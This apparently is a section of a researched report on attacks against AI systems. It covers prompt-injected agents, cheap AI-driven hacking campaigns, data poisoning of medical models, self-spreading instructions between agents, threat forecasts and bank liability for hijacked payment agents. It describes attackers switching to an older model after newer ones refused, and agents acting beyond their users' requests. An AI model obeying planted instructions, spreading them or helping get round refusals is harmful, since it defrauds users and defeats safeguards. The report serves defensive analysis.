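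An average can also hide rare, very large losses. In the first example, a single company that lost $1 million would double the total.

### More agents with more access

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September, reports that businesses mostly used AI to look up information in 2025, but in 2026 they deployed agents that can operate other software and adjust live systems. Mandiant also sees attackers moving from direct chat messages towards indirect prompt injection and tampered AI components. Mandiant investigates break-ins, so it has seen real cases, but it also has an interest in selling protection.

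In August 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include an AI agent by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. In June it had predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, mainly because of high costs, unclear benefits and poor control of risk. Both predictions could come true. The number of systems exposed to attack would then still grow, but by less than the first figure suggests.

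Companies are also preparing for AI agents to make payments. Visa and Mastercard both announced services for purchases by AI agents in April 2025, and Google published technical rules for such payments that September. But these announcements don't show how many people let an agent use their card, and payment companies can build in spending limits before the services become popular.

The number of agents by itself is also a poor measure of exposure. An agent that reads only a company's own price list is much safer than one that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. Several organisations therefore worry mainly about permissions. NCSC Ireland's *NCSC AI risk assessment 2026* (2026) singles out agents that have elevated credentials and can act at scale. ISACA, an association of security and audit professionals, expects attackers to exploit agents' broad but legitimate permissions, and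 recommends giving agents only the permissions they need (*AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups*). The security company Sophos (2026) points to the credentials that connect AI services to other systems. Thieves have already stolen such credentials from the chat agent Drift.

### What an attempt costs

Wiz and the AI security laboratory Irregular tested how cheaply AI agents can hack. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) reports that agents completed sophisticated challenges for under $50 in AI model fees. People would typically have charged close to $100,000 for the same work. These were laboratory tests with a known goal, whereas a real attacker also has to choose a victim and turn stolen data into money.

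In September, Sela (2026) reported in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* that Gambit Security had recovered a server that someone was using to attack hundreds of online shops with open-source AI tools. According to the attacker's own review of 101 completed scans, the cost per target ranged from $3.13 to $79.31 and averaged $25.46.

These are costs per scan, and many scans yield nothing useful. Between 10 and 15 September the attacker launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree, about one for every four attacks. If those attacks cost about as much as the scans, the fees were roughly $100 per compromised company. That is very little for a campaign that took at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records from two companies. The estimate leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of arrest.

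Sela relied partly on the AI tools' own reports of success, which can be wrong, but many of them matched stolen data on the server or malicious code on victims' websites. In November, SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) described another exposed server, where an attacker had used two of the same tools to break into three payment processors and steal 737,793 card records. SOCRadar also sells security services, but having two such findings makes it less likely that either was a one-off.

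The evidence from South Korea is less certain. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that attackers breached at least seven financial institutions, including three of the country's best-known banks, and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. The thefts are established, but officials only suspected the use of AI, and investigators were still working on the case in October.

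On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the attacks' low cost to freely available attack tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

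In all of these cases, criminals used AI to attack ordinary websites and banks, so the prices don't measure the cost of hijacking an AI agent. But they show that persistence has become cheap, and persistence also makes attacks on agents more likely to succeed. A criminal who now pays a few dollars to have software examine a shop's website could pay a similar amount to have it examine the shop's chatbot.

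### Forecasts up to 2028

The NCSC has made some of the clearest forecasts because it uses set phrases for probability. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

The agency's forecasting record so far is respectable but hard to assess. In January 2024, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, but it gave no figure to check this against. The agency's count of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 a year later, then fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. These swings suggest that other causes, and perhaps changes in how the agency classifies incidents, have so far affected the count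 more than AI has.

In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* said that attackers would almost certainly exploit the AI systems that organisations were connecting to their data and operations. It listed direct and indirect prompt injection, software flaws and supply-chain attacks among the available methods. Attacks on Amazon Q, Drift and Cline followed within a year, so the forecast was correct, although one successful attack would have been enough to make it so.

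In the same assessment, the NCSC called fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and said that skilled people would have to stay involved. The campaign against online shops came close to being such an attack. One of the attacker's tools ran for hours without help, from the first search for a weakness to control of a server. But a person typed 1,951 short prompts into another tool over the whole campaign, and the NCSC might not call attacks on familiar weaknesses advanced. Even a fully automated, advanced attack before 2027 would be only weak evidence against the forecast, since events the agency calls unlikely should happen about three times in ten.

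The newest British forecasts are more alarming. On 3 November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In its annual review, the agency considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risks. Two AI models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

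Other forecasters have been vaguer. The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts with the support of over 30 countries and international bodies, left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. In November 2025 Google predicted a significant rise in targeted prompt injection against companies' AI systems during 2026. Demonstrations and planted web pages have multiplied since then, but there is little public evidence of the targeted thefts that the forecast implied. On 11 November Google (2026) published its analysis for 2027, which the Thai news site PostToday (2026) summarises as a forecast of more complex, automated and better-hidden attacks.

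Gartner predicted in October 2024 that 25% of business data breaches would involve the abuse of AI agents by 2028. That looks too high, because Mandiant traced only 3% of the cloud break-ins it investigated in late 2025 to tampered software packages, and only some of those packages were AI tools. Gartner could still be right if investigators count every breach in which a thief finds an agent's credentials as agent abuse.

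Most of these forecasts concern criminals who use AI to attack ordinary systems. They are evidence that attackers will be busier and better equipped, but forecasts about ransomware are little help in predicting whether anyone will poison a model or deceive a support assistant.

### A ranking of nine threats

In the table below, likelihood means the chance that confirmed attacks will be clearly more common in 2029 than in 2026. "Very likely" means above 85%, "likely" 60% to 85%, "uncertain" 30% to 60%, and "unlikely" below 30%. Severity means how much harm a bad but believable case would do. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has the data to calculate them. The order of the rows takes both likelihood and severity into account.

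| Threat | Likelihood of growth | Severity | Best public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious add-ons | Very likely | High | Confirmed attacks |
| Hijacked payment agents | Very likely | Moderate for individuals, high for companies | One borderline confirmed theft, plus attempts |
| Defeated face checks | Very likely | Moderate | Confirmed attacks |
| Deceived support assistants | Likely | Moderate | Confirmed attacks |
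| Manipulated recommendations | Very likely | Low in most cases | Attempts and demonstrations |
| Stolen weights of a leading closed model | Uncertain | Very high | No public case |
| Poisoned training data | Uncertain | High | Laboratory results for language models, attempts against a spam filter |
| Self-spreading instructions between agents | Uncertain | Moderate now, higher if agents become more connected | Laboratory results, plus attempts |
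| Vehicles or robots made to act dangerously | Unlikely | Very high | Demonstrations and laboratory results |

Malicious add-ons are the most likely to grow because they require the least work from the attacker. A single upload can reach thousands of computers, and the add-on can steal passwords without deceiving a model. Marketplaces could make these attacks less frequent by scanning uploads and delaying new releases, but developers install add-ons to get new features quickly.

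Attacks on payment agents rank high despite the limited evidence because a successful attacker gets money immediately, and because there are so few confirmed cases that even a few dozen thefts would be a large increase. The severity depends on spending limits. An attacker could steal little from a household agent limited to $100 a week, but could take a large sum in one transfer from an agent that pays a company's suppliers.

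Criminals already make money by defeating face checks, and more banks and agencies now rely on these checks. Better fakes should lead to more attempts. Losses may grow more slowly, because a bank can also delay a first large transfer. Support assistants are easier to fix than face checks. When one gives strangers access to accounts, the company can correct the flaw for every customer at once, and the publicity around the account takeovers at Meta has probably made other companies more careful. New companies will still repeat earlier mistakes as they connect assistants to refunds and account recovery.

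Manipulating AI recommendations is likely to become routine, like businesses' long-standing efforts to rank higher in search results. Most victims will buy a slightly worse product. The harm could be much greater when someone asks for medical or financial advice, but a bad decision would be hard to trace to a planted note.

It is hard to estimate how likely the theft of a leading model is, because there are few targets and a capable state might try for years. A single theft would be permanent, since the thief could keep copies. Poisoning training data suits a patient government better than a criminal who needs money soon, because the attacker might wait months for the developer to release the model and then find that the poisoning had no effect.

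Attacks on vehicles and robots come last because attackers have little motive for them. Someone who wants to stop a robotaxi, for example, can already do so with a traffic cone. But robotaxis operate in more cities than in 2023, and robots that follow written or spoken instructions could in principle obey a sign put up by a stranger. Extortion might eventually provide the motive that was missing from the 2017 warnings.

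### Instructions that spread between agents

A computer worm copies itself from one machine to the next. The equivalent for AI agents is text that causes an agent to do something and pass the text on to other agents. Such text could affect far more agents than its author contacted.

Researchers showed in 2024 that a worm could spread between AI email assistants. Their experiment, called Morris II after an early internet worm, used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one set-up, about one in five messages written by an affected assistant compromised a new assistant. It treats the experiment as proof only that such a worm is feasible, since nobody had seen one spread over public email.

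The Anthropic and EPFL experiment, published in August 2026 as *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), was more detailed. It tested whether such text could pass along a chain of agents. The agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the conversation, keeping only what they had saved in their files. The researchers used software to develop texts that spread well, including some that got agents to leave an advertisement or delete a user's files.

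If an affected agent meets *k* other agents and passes the text on to a share *p* of them, it affects *kp* agents on average. The text spreads faster and faster when *kp* is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. In the experiment, agents that had saved the text among their own standing instructions passed it on about 55% of the time, so meeting two others each would have been enough to keep it spreading. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on only 17% of the time and would have needed to meet about six.

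The rates varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely and often warned the other agent, while GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task to do often focused on it and did not pass the text on. The brief warning that nearly stopped the spread also worked against texts the software had developed specifically to overcome it. Some agents that had received the warning persuaded affected ones to remove the text from their files.

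The warning can stop the text from spreading without reaching every agent. If each affected agent would otherwise affect five others, giving the warning to more than 80% of agents would reduce that number to less than one on average, and the text would eventually stop spreading. But this calculation assumes that agents meet at random, and a company whose agents all lack the warning could still have its own outbreak.

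Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for real cases on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. Their usual method also failed in a small copy of the network that they built, because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and unrelated posts diluted the text. They achieved moderate spread on one model, but only after adding conventional malware. *AgentWorm* (2026), another laboratory study, also predicts that real outbreaks will be slower and less successful than those in its tests, because people use different settings and busy channels bury the message.

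Attackers also have little need for self-spreading text now. On a social network they can post the same message thousands of times themselves, and on a shared computer one hijacked agent may give them everything they want. They could come to need it inside large companies. If only a finance agent can make payments, and it takes messages only from other agents, an outsider might have to pass instructions through several agents to reach it. The text would be hard to remove, because one missed agent could spread it to the others again.

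### How far the estimates could be wrong

One reason to expect less growth is that criminals still rely on conventional methods. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four conventional ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. As long as these methods work, a thief gains little by learning to deceive an agent. In more than three years of warnings about planted text, there have been many demonstrations but very few victims, as one would expect if the method were less profitable than phishing.

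Defenders also benefit from AI. Horne noted that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. As of early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The AI-driven attacks seen so far are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Models resist hijacking much better than they did in 2024, and companies can cut an agent's permissions in an afternoon if losses start to rise.

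One reason to expect more growth is that attackers can change their habits quickly once someone turns a method into a ready-made tool. The attacks on online shops began in July 2026, and by late November British organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with similar tools. Criminal forums already advertise kits for indirect prompt injection. If one of these kits starts to make money, thousands of people could adopt it without understanding how it works. Many agents also run on the same few models, so a text that works against one agent may work against a large share of them on the same day.

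It would be difficult to keep criminals from getting the necessary AI. The attacker in Sela's investigation switched to an older Claude model after newer ones refused to help, and used Chinese open models for much of the work. Schneier argues in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that restrictions by large companies could delay criminals by "a few months at best", because people can run open models without those restrictions. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

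The lower estimate is more convincing for 2027 than for 2029 because it is based on what criminals do now, and agents are still gaining access to money while the cost of attempts falls. A few confirmed thefts through companies' email or payment agents by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence for the higher estimate. If millions of people let agents pay for things and such thefts remain rare, planted text may be more like the altered road signs than it now seems.

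## What these attacks cost people, and who bears the loss

People have lost money, accounts and private information to attacks on AI systems, but no publicly confirmed attack seems to have injured anyone or led to the wrong medical treatment. Many of the victims never chose to use AI. When an AI agent sends someone's money to a scammer, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the law treats the payment as authorised, and courts and regulators have barely begun to consider this.

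### Five kinds of harm

| Harm | Confirmed victims | Best-documented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of money | Yes | Fraud with faked or disguised faces |
| Loss of accounts or identity | Yes | Instagram takeovers, benefit claims in other people's names |
| Exposure of private information | Yes | Business records copied with credentials from the Drift chat agent |
| Wrong decisions about jobs, credit or medical care | Plausible cases only | Hidden text in job applications |
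| Physical injury | None known | Driverless cars stopped with traffic cones, without known injuries |

Most of the confirmed financial losses came from attacks that fooled face checks. Hijacked assistants account for very little, and the clearest example is the disputed token transfer through Grok. An institution often loses the money first, as the California agency did when it paid Eric Jaklitsch's false unemployment claims, but people whose identities are stolen can also be harmed. During the U.S. benefit frauds of 2020 and 2021, some of these people found their own claims blocked or were sent tax forms for money they had never received.

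The renters whose identity documents were used in the Amsterdam bank fraud never dealt with the bank's face check. But other criminals used the accounts for further fraud, so an innocent person could become the first suspect.

A person's private information can also leak through a company they have only written to. The records stolen in the Drift case belonged to businesses but included details of their customers. The people shown in the intimate images linked to the Storm-2139 group may never have used an AI product.

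Wrong decisions are harder to document. If hidden text in CVs has ever worked, some honest applicants must have lost interviews to people who used it, but no named applicant is publicly known to have missed out on a job this way. There is even less evidence about credit decisions. Many lenders score applications with models that use figures such as income and past repayments, so planted text is less able to affect the result than it is with a CV.

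Several American families have sued chatbot companies over deaths that followed long conversations with the companies' chatbots. The lawsuits mostly allege that the chatbots were badly designed, and the deaths are not evidence that an outsider attacked the systems.

### Tests on medical models

The best evidence about manipulated decisions comes from medicine, and all of it is from laboratory studies. In January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University reported in *Nature Medicine* that small language models gave harmful answers modestly more often when medical misinformation replaced 0.001% of their training text. The researchers needed 2,000 false articles, which cost about $5 to generate.

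The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would have missed the problem. A filter that compared the models' answers with a database of established medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

Attackers could also tamper with the inputs to a trained model. In *Nature Communications* in 2025, Jan Clusmann and colleagues described 594 attacks on four models that could interpret medical images. The researchers put written instructions in the images, some too faint for a person to notice. All four models were vulnerable, and the instructions could make them overlook visible tumours.

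That December, a South Korean team published a test in *JAMA Network Open* that simulated an attacker secretly adding text to a patient's messages to a chatbot. The chatbots gave the unsafe advice the attacker wanted in 102 of 108 conversations. Some scenarios involved recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to pregnant patients. The main test used small, cheap models that were already dated, so its success rate is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would respond.

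Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested 20 models in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The models accepted false medical claims about 47% of the time when the claims appeared in realistic hospital discharge notes, but about 9% of the time when they came from social media posts. This suggests that one false line in a patient's record could mislead a model more easily than an online rumour could.

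None of these studies involved real patients, and a doctor might have caught the errors. An attacker would usually need access to the record or image, and someone with that access could harm a patient without deceiving any AI. In *Science* in 2019, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues suggested a more ordinary motive, money. A doctor or clinic might alter an image so that an insurer's software approves a payment. The patient could then have an unnecessary procedure or a false diagnosis on file for years. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a case, but investigators could easily mistake one for an ordinary misdiagnosis.

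### Who is most exposed

The Instagram takeovers put people without two-factor authentication at risk. Not all of them were careless, since a second factor is harder to use for someone who shares a phone or often changes numbers.

Victims may also wait longer for help if, as at Meta, they depend on automated support and cannot reach a human. The press will notice when a former president's official account posts propaganda, but a shopkeeper who sells through Instagram has less influence and may lose income every day the account is gone.

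Small firms often use the same kinds of passwords and payment tools as larger companies, but have no security staff. In the United States, they also have weaker legal protection than consumers, because the main limits on losses from unauthorised electronic payments cover only consumers' accounts. For business transfers, a bank can often leave the loss with the customer if it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. A sole trader whose AI bookkeeper pays a false invoice could therefore lose the full amount.

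Job applicants and patients are at a further disadvantage because they rarely see the systems that assess them. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and EU data-protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions. These rights help only people who suspect a mistake. A rejected applicant who gets a standard letter has no reason to ask whether a rival's CV contained hidden text.

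These differences are inferred from how the attacks work, not from counts of victims by income, age or firm size.

### Agents inside customers' bank accounts

Suppose a woman gives a third-party AI agent her bank login and asks it to find and pay a plumber. A web page it reads contains a planted instruction, and the agent sends $2,000 to a scammer. The bank sees the correct password and an ordinary transfer. She notices the next morning and reports it.

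By October 2026 American banks were worried about AI agents gaining access to customers' accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that large banks had detected outside agents in these accounts, usually let in by customers who had shared their logins. Some agents had phoned call centres or seemed to take actions their users had not requested. Many banks could not tell whether an agent was acting on a customer's instructions.

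This account relies on unnamed sources and includes no count of agents or example of a customer who lost money. According to those sources, Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but it said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". These detections are evidence of exposure rather than attacks, because an agent that logs in with its user's permission may break the bank's rules but has not been hijacked.

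Citi said it did not let AI agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in them, though customers could still let certain outside services view their information. Bank of America wanted a human to approve money leaving an account and was still working out who would be liable for payments made by AI (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

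### The new terms

Banks also rewrote their contracts. JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on 27 October, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*. The bank now forbids third parties from logging in with a customer's details, and customers who give an outside AI access anyway accept all the risks and losses, even if the agent does something unintended. Citi and PNC changed their terms in mid-November, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

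Wells Fargo's changes took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement is stricter, and *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a clause under which an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank also says it does not review what agents do, even when someone has manipulated their inputs, such as by prompt injection. The case of the woman who wanted a plumber is therefore very close to one the agreement describes.

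Customers must also withdraw an agent's permission themselves, keep proof and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until they notify the bank. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said that customers can cancel an agent's access outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it. That is a fair reason to require notice. But Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop and it carries on anyway.

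Wells Fargo has extended to software a rule it had written for relatives and employees. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorised, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend". But an employee who steals may be easier to identify and sue, and a stranger can't usually take over an employee by putting invisible text on a web page.

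Banks also have a commercial interest in these restrictions. Agents that move savings to whichever account pays the most interest would make deposits more expensive for banks. Citi's new terms do not cover its own AI agents. For now, the effect on customers is probably small. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said most people do not know what agents are, let alone use them.

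### Whether the payment was authorised

The terms apply only as far as the law allows. In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E usually limits a consumer's loss to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. If the same limit applied to the $2,000 plumber payment, the customer would lose $50 and the bank $1,950, but she could lose the full amount if the payment counts as authorised.

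Regulation E's protection against unauthorized transfers excludes those made by anyone whom the customer gave access to her account, until she tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. The bank can argue that this exclusion covers an AI agent's payments because she gave the agent her login. But the exclusion refers to a "person", which software is not, although the company that runs it may count as one. If the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, the bank can argue instead that she made the payment herself.

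Her best argument is that the scammer used her agent to initiate the payment without her authority. American regulators already treat a transfer as unauthorised when a thief gets a customer's login by fraud and uses it, but her case is harder because this scammer never had her login.

A customer would have a stronger case if someone hacked the agent's maker, stole her password and used it directly, because she never gave the thief access. But Citi may treat even these transfers as authorised, according to *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026), a blog post that relies on TechCrunch's reporting. That term may be one of the hardest to defend because, under federal law, a contract cannot waive a consumer's rights under these rules, and the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. The bank also can't increase her share of the loss just because she was careless.

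Colliander reports that neither courts nor regulators have tested how the exclusion applies to AI agents. Banks had anticipated the problem. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, held a symposium on consumer protection in autumn 2025 and then published *Agentic AI Payments*. In mid-2026, American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* still listed who bears the loss from an agent's mistakes as an open question.

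A ruling may take time, partly because Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions. A regulator could act sooner. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether large banks are shifting these losses unfairly.

### The same payment in Britain and the EU

British and EU law also distinguishes unauthorised payments from authorised ones. The table shows how the rules in force in late 2026 usually apply to a consumer's bank transfer.

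| Place | Customer's loss if the payment was unauthorised | Customer's loss if it was authorised |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually up to $50 with prompt notice, more after a delay | Usually all of it |
| Britain | Up to £35, unless she committed fraud or was grossly negligent | Often no more than £100, if the scam-refund rules apply |
| European Union | Up to €50, unless she committed fraud or was grossly negligent | Usually all of it |

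Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of scams that use domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, and the sending bank may deduct up to £100 from the refund. Very small businesses and charities are also eligible. But the rules describe a scammer who deceives a consumer into paying, so in the plumber case a bank could object that the scammer deceived only the software.

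Gross negligence could also matter more in Britain and the EU, because a bank might argue that a customer who gives her password to an unapproved agent is grossly negligent. An agent that connects through a licensed payment service avoids part of this problem, because the service can start payments without the customer giving her password to a stranger. The service must also compensate the bank for unauthorised payments that were its fault. Constantin mentions a warning from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that companies building AI agents may need its authorisation, which could place similar duties on more of them.

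EU negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025, including refunds for people deceived by criminals posing as their bank. The rules were not yet in force in late 2026, and it is unclear whether these refunds would cover losses caused by a hijacked AI agent.

### The agent's maker and the website

The customer could also try to recover her money from the company that made the agent, but its contract will probably limit what she can claim. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount a customer paid over the previous year. The bank might also seek compensation from the agent's maker. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* require outsiders who access account data through its systems to compensate the bank, including for losses from breaches of the outsiders' own systems. A court would also have to decide whether a company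 accepts such terms when its agent logs in as a customer.

Product liability law is better suited to injuries than to stolen money. A new EU directive treats software as a product, and a maker cannot reduce its liability just because a hacker exploited the defect. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not purely financial losses. A patient injured by a hijacked medical device might therefore have a claim, while the woman who lost $2,000 does not. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so earlier law still covers older products. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

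Britain still relies on a 1987 product liability law that does not clearly cover software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, has been reviewing it. In the United States, whether product liability law covers software varies by state. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a boy's death, but American courts often refuse such claims when the only loss is money.

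If the website's owner planted the instruction, the owner is the obvious person to sue, though a scammer can be hard to find. If a visitor hid it in a comment on an innocent site, suing the site is unlikely to succeed, because American law generally protects sites from liability for what their users post. EU law also protects them, unless they know about illegal material and fail to remove it.

Paying by card could change who bears the loss. Card networks let customers dispute some payments, for example when goods never arrive, and a successful dispute usually takes the money back from the merchant's side. With a bank transfer to a scammer, there is no merchant to recover the money from. Under the terms and laws in force in late 2026, an American who lets an agent pay by transfer should expect to bear the loss unless she is willing to contest it.

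### What companies must report

Several laws require companies to report security incidents, though none covers every attack on an AI system.

| Rule | What it requires | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| EU and British data-protection law | Organisations report most personal data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours | 2018 |
| US securities rules | Listed companies disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it important to investors | December 2023 |
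| EU rules for financial firms | Banks and other financial companies report major technology incidents | January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced general models | Developers report serious incidents to the authorities | August 2025 |
| California's law on advanced AI | Large developers report critical safety incidents to the state | January 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours | September 2026 |

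The EU rule on exploited flaws comes closest to covering an attack on an agent, but it applies to products, and many AI services run only on their provider's computers. It also depends on the maker recognising a flaw, and a company may see prompt injection as a known limitation of all language models rather than a fault in its own product. The AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but in 2026 EU lawmakers moved to postpone the main duties until December 2027.

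The $2,000 payment to the fake plumber would probably not trigger any of these reports. It might not involve a data breach, and it is far too small to count as a major incident at a bank. The bank would record it as a disputed transfer, indistinguishable from thousands of others. Banks could make such thefts easier to count by asking on their fraud forms whether an AI agent made the payment.
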